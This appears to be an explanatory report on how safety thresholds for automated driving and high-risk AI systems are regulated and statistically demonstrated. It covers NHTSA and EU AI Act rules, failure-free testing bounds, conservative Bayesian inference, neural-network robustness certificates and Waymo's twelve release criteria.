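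NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems on 10 March 2026 and expects them to lead to one or more federal standards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that at the end of July the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather the data. If NHTSA waits for the consortium to finish before issuing the standards, they will not arrive before the middle of 2029.

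The United States also voted for the UN's global regulation, and it is not obvious how that regulation will fit with US rules. A safety case is an argument, and competent reviewers can disagree about whether it succeeds, so NHTSA could require manufacturers to have one and still need measurable requirements. The agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It is collecting comments until July 2027 for new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases.

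Until there is a standard, much of the federal judgement about safety happens in decisions on exemptions. A company whose vehicle lacks equipment that existing standards demand, such as mirrors or pedals, can ask NHTSA for permission to sell it. One legal ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. In July 2026 NHTSA gave the taxi company Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi, covering parts of eight standards. The agency can widen or narrow Zoox's operations as the technology changes. This lets the agency begin cautiously, but it decides what is safe enough one company at a time, so a competitor cannot look up the threshold in advance.

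Congress has considered two versions of the threshold. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to certify, on the basis of a safety case, that their systems pose no unreasonable risk of accidents. It would also raise the number of vehicles a company may deploy from 2,500 to 90,000. The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 and was still waiting for the full committee in May, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Under a transport bill released that month, safety cases for driverless lorries would have to show that the lorries are at least as safe as those with human drivers, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The transport department would have two years to write the standard.

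NHTSA's latest proposal, from October 2026, would set requirements for the optional lights that mark a vehicle as automated. The lights would have to be cyan and meet requirements for position, brightness and visibility, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Such requirements are much easier to state objectively than a requirement for how well a car drives.

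### "Judged to be acceptable" in the EU AI Act

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable". The article covers systems that cannot be compared with a human driver, such as software that screens job applicants, decides on loans or forms part of a medical device. Road vehicles are largely outside it because they have their own approval rules, and general-purpose models fall under other articles and a code of practice.

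The article thus limits both the risk from each hazard and the total risk. The total is hard to calculate because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and there is no agreed unit for adding up harms as different as a wrongly rejected job application and a broken arm.

The phrase also leaves open who judges. In practice the provider judges first, as part of its own risk management. For most uses in areas such as hiring, education and credit, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check before sale, without an outside body. For AI in a medical device, an independent certifier may examine the provider's reasoning under the rules for such devices. National authorities can intervene once a system is on the market. Technical standards are meant to give providers, certifiers and authorities firmer criteria, but a standards committee has no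 better mandate than the provider to decide how many unfair rejections are tolerable.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Under the postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025, they start by 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Commission's first draft also told providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable, as it had been for medical devices. The wording also hides that somebody has to weigh costs and values. They preferred the European Parliament's version, which required the provider's judgement of what risk is acceptable to be reasonable. Courts already apply that idea in negligence cases, where they consider how likely and how serious a harm was and what it would have cost to prevent.

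The final text requires providers to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible". This is better for a provider facing a risk that no known technique can remove, but it doesn't mention cost. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants, and €20 million of new training data would reduce this to 2.9%. That is technically feasible, so on a literal reading the provider has to pay. The provider could argue that the Act should not be read as requiring such a large expense for such a small gain, because another paragraph of the article refers to an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures. This argument is plausible, but it would be much easier to win if the text required only reasonable reductions.

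Fraser and Bello y Villarino also wanted regulators to give detailed guidance on what is acceptable, and the people affected to have a real say in it. The Act addresses the second point in one sentence of its preamble, which says that providers should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", as judged by the provider.

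## How much testing is needed to show that risk is below a threshold

A manufacturer that adopts the European figure of one death per 10 million hours still has to show that its vehicles meet it. Running them for a million hours without a death would prove little, because vehicles five times as deadly as the limit allows would have about a 60% chance of doing the same.

### The failure-free bound

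Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 trials, where a trial could be a journey, an emergency stop or a chatbot's answer. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and one trial has no influence on another, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1/10,000, a system would complete 1,000 trials without failing about 90% of the time. The tester needs a run so long that a system at the limit would complete it only 5% of the time:

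(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) = −2.9957 ÷ −0.000100005 ≈ 29,956.

After about 30,000 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At that confidence level, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure-rate limit when the limit is small, so a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many trials. Showing that a system meets the European figure would take about 30 million hours without a death.

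If the system fails once, the tester has to consider the chance that a system at the limit would fail at most once:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The solution is about 47,400 trials. With two failures it is about 63,000.

Before testing starts, the tester should choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Someone who plans for 30,000 trials, sees a failure and then decides to continue to 47,400 gives the system a second chance to pass. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass this combined test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

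### A low estimate and a confident one

A system with no recorded failures can have weaker evidence of safety than one with several, if it has been tested much less. Suppose system A has had no failures in 1,000 trials and system B has had 20 in a million. At 95% confidence, B's results rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 34,000, but A's cannot rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the results are enough to show that B meets it, but not that A does. A may well be the safer system, since the best simple estimate of its failure rate is zero, compared with 1 in 50,000 for B, but it would need more testing to establish that.

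"95% confidence" means that a system over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 prototypes, of which 10 never fail and 90 are just over the limit. After 30,000 trials each, all 10 good prototypes pass, and so do about 4 or 5 of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the prototypes that pass are over the limit. If 90 had been good and 10 bad, fewer than 1% of those that pass would be over the limit. The probability that a passing system is safe therefore depends partly on what the tester had reason to believe about it beforehand.

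### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied the failure-free bound to cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a developer would need

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries are more common, and the same test for the rate of reported injuries takes only 3.9 million miles.

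A very safe car could still fail the test. A car with a fifth of the death rate of human drivers, roughly what Liu and colleagues' respondents wanted, has a 45% chance of being in at least one fatal crash within 275 million miles. If the tester allows up to two deaths, the test takes about 580 million miles, and the same car would pass about 87% of the time.

Showing a modest improvement is much harder. Kalra and Paddock's formula for this is

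n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − r))²,

where h is the human death rate and r the car's true rate. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the car really is better, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. For a car 20% safer than human drivers, the result is more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100. Without the requirement of an 80% chance of success, 5 billion miles would do, but the safer car would then fail half the time. For a car only 5% safer, the figure is 215 billion miles. The difference between the two rates is squared, so halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the distance.

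Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving alone to show that their cars were safe. This matters for positive risk balance, the German ethics commission's requirement that automated cars cause less harm than human drivers. If a car only just met this requirement, its developer could not prove that through test-driving alone before the car went on sale.

### What fleets have made testable

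In 2016, no developer had as many as 100 cars. The driverless taxi company Waymo now runs over 4,000 and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in RAND's best-known result.

Those miles were not free of deaths, however. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was killed by another car, as tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 to about 435 million miles. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 435 million in spring 2027, if it had no other fatal crash. (The comparison is a little harsh on Waymo. A death in a crash between two cars counts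 fully against its fleet, but the national rate divides that death by the miles of all vehicles, including both of those involved.)

The benchmark death rate is also uncertain. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, which changes the required death-free distance from about 272 to 214 million miles. Waymo's taxis also drive mainly in cities, so the national rate, which includes motorways and country roads, may be the wrong benchmark. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

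Detecting a 20% reduction in injuries would take 161 million miles, but about 8 million are usually enough if the true injury rate is a fifth of the human rate. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an early comparison over 7.1 million miles already found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries, and a later one over 56.7 million miles had enough data to split the crashes into eleven types. Researchers outside Waymo, at the American insurers' research institute, compared overall crash rates using about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

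### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers in civil aviation faced the same problem in the 1990s. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they concluded that confidence in a very low failure rate has to come partly from sources other than safe operation. For a car, these sources include its design, its development process and the results of tests done before its first public journey. The calculation of the failure-free bound uses none of this evidence.

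Bayesian statistics can take them into account. The assessor starts with a prior, a statement of how probable each possible failure rate is, and updates it as results come in. But nobody has an opinion about every possible rate. An assessor who picks a convenient curve for the prior adds assumptions without evidence, and when the test has produced no failures, the answer may depend heavily on that curve.

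Conservative Bayesian inference, which goes back to a 2011 paper by Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues, requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this figure". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose a developer aims for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, and an assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the car meets this goal. The test still only has to show that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, p. If no one dies in the test, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on a car that only just meets the goal, with death rate g, and the remaining 10% on a car with a death rate barely above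 p, which is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect.

The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death shifts the odds slightly towards the good car, and the distance required is

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (p − g) = 0.747 ÷ 0.0000000108 ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who is only 10% sure at the start has odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. The two methods require the same distance when the assessor is about 50% sure.

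A death during testing greatly increases the distance required. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it. For the assessor who started at 90%, applying the theorem to the same limit now gives about 1.6 billion miles, over twenty times the original distance. With the RAND method, one death adds only 160 million miles. An assessor who relied on a claim of near-perfection to shorten the test has to accept a much longer one when a death casts doubt on that claim, even if the new distance looks excessive.

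The method assumes that the chance of a death is the same in every mile, that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others, and that the car does not change. It also needs a lower limit on the failure rate, since even perfect software cannot prevent a burst tyre. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

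Most of the argument is then about how to justify the 90% confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that an assessor could base it on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can check with established methods, and on how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be sound. This is reasonable for a small piece of conventional software but much harder to justify for a neural network, and 90% confidence that a new kind of car is 100 times as safe as human drivers is a bold claim to make before the car has driven anywhere. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists the method as one way to support a safety case, where outsiders can at least see the figure and challenge it.

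Developers can also build confidence in stages, starting with a few cars and adding more as safe miles accumulate. A fleet that drives 1 million miles at five times the human death rate has only about a 5% chance of killing someone, so the harm from a mistaken prior is limited at first. In 2022 Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how to limit the risk at each stage.

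### A certificate for neural networks

Road tests measure a whole vehicle. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate for a single neural network. An inspector could issue the certificate without examining the network's internal workings.

In the first stage, before any testing, a public authority rather than the developer sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure. It also sets the range of variations the network must handle, such as glare, sensor noise or different phrasings of a question.

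The second stage checks the network against them, using two existing methods called RoMA and gRoMA:

1. The tester draws a random sample of inputs from one category, such as photographs of pedestrians, and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each photograph, RoMA generates many randomly altered copies within the permitted range and runs them through the network.
3. For every copy it records the highest score that the network gave to a wrong answer.
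4. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and if they do not, tries to transform them so that they do.
5. From the curve it calculates how likely a wrong answer is to score high enough to count as a failure. This allows it to estimate failures too rare to appear among the copies.
6. gRoMA averages the results over all the photographs and adds a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

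The network gets its certificate only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ. Anyone else can repeat the test with the same settings and may find that the certificate was wrong, which is an advantage over a file of process documents.

In earlier experiments on small, 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1% from an exact count and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In another earlier experiment, which tested language models with random typing errors, RoMA estimated that the models were robust 94.44% and 93.94% of the time, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. The scores in that test often did not follow a bell curve, so RoMA could not guarantee its estimates, even though they were close.

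Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic emergency braking system. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, the aviation standard for functions such as flight control, and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They report no new measurements, so the example shows how the steps fit together but not that a real braking system could pass.

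It is doubtful that one could, at that limit. An error of 0.17 percentage points, as in the typing test, is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. The margin is another obstacle. With n photographs and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives

margin = √(ln(100) ÷ 2n),

and reducing this to 10⁻⁹ takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs. For a limit of a few in a hundred, about 23,000 photographs would bring the margin down to one percentage point, which is quite feasible. The framework therefore looks usable for tasks where fairly frequent mistakes are tolerable, and out of reach for the example chosen to illustrate it.

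The limit is per hour, but the test gives a probability per altered image, and a camera takes thousands of images an hour. Weights for how often each condition occurs could help convert one to the other, but Levy and Perl describe the weights for glare and scratches only as high or low. The test also leaves out photographs that the network misclassified before they were altered, so a detector that missed 1 pedestrian in 50 in perfect conditions could still get an excellent score on the other 49.

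Levy and Perl acknowledge several limits. Random sampling can miss a narrow region of inputs where the network fails badly. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a conservative bound that a safe network may not qualify for a certificate. And the certificate applies only within the range of variations that the authority chose, which may not match conditions on the road.

### When test results do not carry over

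All these calculations require the tests to resemble actual use. Suppose a delivery robot fails on 1 journey in 100,000 when it is dry and on 1 in 1,000 when it rains. If it rains on 1% of the test journeys, the overall rate is

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 50,000,

comfortably below a limit of 1 in 10,000. In a town where it rains on 20% of journeys, the same robot fails about once in 4,800. Engineers call the mix of conditions that a system meets in service its operational profile, and Dong and colleagues build it into their estimates for machine learning because reliability depends on how people use a system. With a chatbot, the mix may be hard to know at all. Small changes to the format of a harmful request can switch leading language models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time, according to research cited in *Bounding the Black Box*.

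Developers often depart from the operational profile deliberately, testing difficult scenarios on a track or in simulation so that they don't have to drive thousands of uneventful miles to see one child run into the road. But Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a car can pass every scenario on a list and still have an unknown crash rate. To calculate the rate, developers have to know how often each scenario occurs in traffic and how closely a simulated crash matches a real one. Finding more faults does not necessarily make the car much safer either. In a study of large IBM systems, over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause failures most often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither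 kind of testing is always better.

Failures may also be linked. If a tester writes 300 questions for a chatbot and makes 100 slightly reworded copies of each, the 30,000 answers may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a failure-rate limit of only about 1 in 100. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when an assessor is not sure that trials are independent, confidence rises at first as successes accumulate but eventually falls. This is because a very long run without failures may mean only that the system has been operating in easy conditions, such as months of good weather.

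A safety monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should, and a log may record a failure without its type. Salako and Muhammad also found that an assessor who counts all failures together and applies conservative Bayesian inference to the total can end up overconfident. They recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two types and using the lowest value.

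Testing can miss rare disasters even when the trials are independent and realistic. Suppose that a system kills one person in 1 of every 10,000 trials, and 1,000 people in 1 of every million. The rarer accident accounts for ten times as many expected deaths as the common one, but has only a 3% chance of occurring in a test of 30,000 trials. A low rate of minor crashes is therefore weak evidence about disasters, unless engineers can show that both have the same causes.

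A failure rate measured on ordinary questions is nearly meaningless when someone is attacking the system. A chatbot might give dangerous instructions in response to only 1 in a million ordinary questions, but someone who finds such a question can produce the failure at will and post the question online for others to use. RoMA covers accidental variations, not deliberate attacks. Testers can pay people to search for such weaknesses, but whether they find one in a month depends on their skill and effort, so an unsuccessful search does not give a probability that others will fail too.

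### Updates and new cities

Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version tested. If a developer changes the software after 275 million failure-free miles, none of those miles count toward the failure-free bound for the new version. Developers normally update their cars while testing continues, so a fleet's total mileage usually combines miles driven by many different versions.

Ignoring the old miles altogether seems wasteful when the change is small. Zhao, Salako and colleagues worked out how much they are worth. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the assessor who was 90% sure that it met the engineering goal. The miles that version B then needs depend on how sure the assessor is that B is at least as safe as A:

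| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further death-free miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The figure in the last row is higher than the 69 million miles A needed because the assessor began with 90% confidence that A was 100 times as safe as human drivers, but can say only that B is probably no worse than A. An assessor with independent grounds for the same 90% confidence in B could require just 69 million miles. The same calculation applies if the company moves the same software to another city, where the assessor must judge whether the new streets are as easy as the old ones.

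A 1% doubt about an update therefore costs 19 million miles, and many developers release updates every few weeks. Repeating a cheap automated test is much easier, and Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update, against the same δ. Even then, the authority has to keep track of the attempts. If a developer submits 20 slightly different versions that are all exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is

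1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The developer could then release that version with a genuine certificate of 95% confidence. To prevent this, the authority would have to count the failed attempts as evidence or require a stricter test each time.

Some operators do not know when their system has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on a language model owned by another company, which may update it without notice. A hospital could test such an application on 30,000 cases in March and by April be using an updated model that nobody has tested on those cases.

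## How a developer argues that a system is ready: Waymo's approval process

Waymo cannot drive hundreds of millions of test miles with every new version of its software, so it decides whether a version is ready by combining smaller tests, simulations and internal reviews. The company says in *Safe to Deploy* that no developer had published as much detail about its safety processes before.

Two papers contain most of that detail. Favarò and colleagues (2023) explain how Waymo builds its safety case. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before a release. Neither paper is the safety case itself, so readers can judge Waymo's method but see little of its evidence.

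### Three kinds of hazard

Waymo sorts hazards by where they come from. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot caused by the placement of its sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet on public streets, such as an intruder getting into a car.

The categories overlap, and the remedy for a hazard in one category may come from another. For example, Waymo could deal with a blind spot by adding a sensor or by programming the car to slow down wherever its view is poor.

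For behavioural hazards, Favarò and colleagues ask five questions about each test:

- How severe is the harm it covers?
- Did the car start the conflict, or respond to somebody else's mistake?
- Does the test concern traffic law, staying out of conflicts, or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun?
- Is everything on the car working?
- Does the test judge single events or averages?

The answers show where the tests leave gaps. For example, Waymo's collision avoidance test covers only conflicts that other people start when the Waymo car is in working order. Other tests therefore have to cover the car's own mistakes and breakdowns.

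The safety case must then show that each criterion is reasonable and give credible evidence that the system meets it. To guard against one-sided arguments, its writers must also record the limits of each argument and the alternatives they rejected. Favarò and colleagues concede that a well-made argument does not mean the system is good.

### The twelve criteria

| What it tests | Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
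|---|---|---|
| Design | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
| Design | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, and with what consequences |
| Design | Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How the car reacts to other people's dangerous mistakes, compared with an attentive human driver |
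| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
| Driving | Impeded progress | How often and how long the car stops improperly, delays traffic or gets stranded |
| Driving | Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
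| Driving | High-severity assessment | How the car handles situations that could badly injure someone |
| Handling of problems | Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm that each known software bug could plausibly cause |
| Handling of problems | Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Handling of problems | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and suspend the cars |

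System safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety depend largely on whether employees have carried out a process properly. These processes are necessary because a team can't measure the risk of a hazard it hasn't looked for, but a team can complete every planned analysis and still miss something.

The criterion on impeded progress covers harm that crash statistics may leave out, such as the delay to a fire engine stuck behind a stopped taxi.

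### Collision avoidance against an attentive driver

Waymo calls its model driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The model represents someone who is sober and watching the danger when it appears. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how the company uses it:

1. Engineers choose a situation in which another road user does something surprising, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the back of a double-parked lorry.
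2. They run Waymo's software through it in simulation, mostly using sensor data from a test track.
3. They put the model driver in the same situation and let it try braking, swerving left and swerving right. The best of the three outcomes counts.
4. For both drivers, they record whether there was a collision and estimate how likely it was to injure somebody seriously.
5. They add up the results within groups of similar situations. Waymo's software has to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both collisions and serious injuries.

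The model's reaction time depends on how suddenly the danger develops. Waymo (2022) gives the example of a car in front that brakes hard, to which people react quickly, whereas they take longer over a danger that builds up slowly. In the model this is a straight line:

reaction time = a + b × time the surprise takes to develop.

Lowering the value of *a* makes the model driver react faster and the test harder to pass. Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, who are more easily hurt.

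Nobody drives as well as this model all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then. A real driver also has to pick one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would have turned out. The model is therefore a stricter benchmark than an average driver, and it is one way to define the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules.

The injury thresholds are less consistent. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5% in a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child pedestrian, or 10% for an adult pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist. An impact with an 8% chance of seriously injuring an adult pedestrian would therefore count only as a collision, while a crash between two cars with the same chance of serious injury would count as a serious injury event.

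Before Waymo launched its driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 of these scenarios in 35 groups, and the software passed. The company also repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies to check that the simulation did not predict fewer collisions than happened on the track.

The result depends on whether the scenarios include the situations the car will meet. Kusano and colleagues checked this against 419 simulated collisions from road testing, each of which began with another road user's mistake. The scenario library had no equivalent for 106 of them, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios. Kusano and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the library already covered the rest, but a quarter is a large gap for a test that supports a decision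 to remove the driver.

The test also cannot produce a crash rate, because it does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. It does not estimate what happens next, such as whether another vehicle rear-ends a taxi that has braked hard for a child.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), another study, which Waymo first released in 2022, reconstructed real fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. It then simulated Waymo's system in place of the driver who had to respond. The system prevented 12 of 16 collisions and removed 93% of the serious injury risk, while the attentive-driver model prevented 10 and removed 84%. A difference of two collisions is small, but the system left less injury risk than the model in every simulated event.

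The rule may have changed since 2022. In the 2025 version, each group of scenarios has its own minimum passing score. Waymo does not publish these scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system can now pass a group with a worse result than the model's.

### Predicted collisions by severity

Estimating a crash rate before launch is difficult because test cars usually have a trained person on board who takes over when something looks wrong. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo simulates each takeover to work out whether the car would have hit something if the person had done nothing. Waymo can also replay old journeys with the new software in control. It adds the simulated collisions to the real ones, sorts them by severity, and compares the rates with a benchmark for human drivers.

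Suppose that test cars drive 2 million miles, with 2 real collisions and 6 simulated ones. Seven of the eight are minor and one is serious. The comparison, with an invented human benchmark, is then:

| Collisions per million miles | Waymo's prediction | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Serious | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The car looks safer overall but slightly worse on serious collisions, which a single total would have hidden. But the serious rate comes from one simulated event. If the other driver had been modeled as braking half a second earlier, the rate might have been zero. Waymo therefore also considers how confident it is in the difference, whether predictions have improved since earlier versions, and how the car behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

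The human benchmark is also uncertain. Waymo (2020) rejects both an ordinary driving test and a comparison only with drunk or distracted drivers as too easy. It aims for a "nominal safe driver" in the same operating conditions, but acknowledges that crash records seldom match those conditions closely and contain few of the most severe events.

### Situations that could badly injure someone

The most severe crashes are too rare for a predicted rate to be very informative, so Waymo examines them separately. It asks whether its tests cover the foreseeable situations with a high potential for injury, how confident it can be that few unknown ones remain, and how the car performs in the known ones. Unlike the collision avoidance test, this assessment includes conflicts that the car itself starts.

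Waymo can track how fast it discovers new kinds of dangerous situation, though it cannot count the ones nobody has thought of. If a first round of testing reveals 40 new kinds, a second 10 and a third 2, the search may be nearly complete, or the tests may all have been run on similar streets. A low rate of discovery in suburban Chandler, for example, would have been poor evidence about San Francisco. When Waymo was preparing to expand to San Francisco, its test cars were 50 times as likely to come across a crowd of more than 20 pedestrians there as in Chandler.

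Waymo sorts these situations by type of conflict and gives priority to the common ones. The criterion gives the cut-off for "common" only as "X%".

### Why Waymo does not add up the results

In 2025, Favarò and colleagues wrote that a fully quantitative sum of risks from so many different sources is "not currently achievable". Senior staff instead look at all twelve results together and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

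The results for the different criteria can't simply be added together, because a collision rate and a list of unresolved software bugs have no common unit. The criteria also overlap. A single crash with a cyclist could affect the collision avoidance score, the predicted collision rate and the assessment of vulnerable road users, so adding the results would count it three times.

Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 instead recommends summing risk over the whole system. A car could pass all twelve criteria and still be too dangerous in total, like the car with ten hazards in the earlier example. Waymo is partly protected because the predicted collision rate is already a total for one large source of harm, crashes caused by the way the car drives. But that rate would not include the expected harm from a cyberattack, for example, so Waymo has to use judgement to account for harms of that kind.

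Waymo can also use its judgement to accept a result that got worse. In one group of pedestrian scenarios before the San Francisco launch, a new version of the software had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Engineers found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. They considered this more cautious, the software still met the criterion, and they made no changes. The explanation is plausible, and a strict rule against any decline might have kept the worse version in use, but the same discretion would also let a company explain away a real warning.

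None of the criteria automatically overrides the others, and failing one seldom decides whether Waymo approves a release, although single events have blocked releases. An outsider could not tell from the published criteria alone which combination of results would make Waymo refuse a release.

Other developers also rely on judgement. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries and found that the companies based release decisions on both measurements and engineering experience. None had a universal threshold. Two experts said time and resources affected how much testing they did. The sample is small and includes nobody based in the United States, but the findings suggest Waymo's approach is fairly normal for the industry.

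### Who decides

Each of Waymo's methods has an expert owner who runs it, proposes its targets and reports on each new version. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The safety board makes the final decision. In 2020 it consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, according to Waymo.

The same people set the targets, in the same order. Owners propose them, the committee turns them into guidance, and the board approves them before the evaluation starts. The timing matters because a company that chose its threshold after seeing the results could always pick one the system had met. But the board that approves the threshold also decides whether the system may launch despite missing it, and some board members may be responsible for getting the product to market.

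### Limiting the risk at approval

The board can accept a version, reject it, or approve it with restrictions. It can exclude difficult conditions, such as dense fog, or limit how many miles the fleet drives and where. It can also put the software on part of the fleet first and watch whether the cars perform as predicted.

Suppose Waymo expects a new version to cause 0.2 serious injuries per million miles and plans to drive 10 million miles with it. The expected harm is

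10 × 0.2 = 2 serious injuries.

If the board caps the fleet at 5 million miles, this becomes

5 × 0.2 = 1 serious injury.

The cap halves the expected harm but doesn't make the software safer, so a passenger runs the same risk on each trip. A cap can therefore help a fleet meet a limit on total harm, but not a limit on the rate of harm, such as the European figure of one death per 10 million hours.

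Choosing locations can reduce the average rate. Suppose the 5 million miles are split equally between a dry city, with 0.1 serious injuries per million miles, and a rainy one, with 0.3. Moving to 4 million miles in the dry city and 1 million in the rainy one lowers the expected number from 1 to

4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

Whether a cap makes the roads safer depends on how people travel instead. If they cover the other 5 million miles in ordinary cars that cause 0.5 serious injuries per million miles, those journeys add 2.5 injuries. The total is then 3.5 with the cap and 2 without it. But if Waymo's cars are much more dangerous than Waymo predicted and cause 2 serious injuries per million miles, the total is 12.5 with the cap and 20 without it. A cap is most useful while the company is unsure of its prediction, and becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that the cars are safer than human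 drivers.

### What outsiders can check

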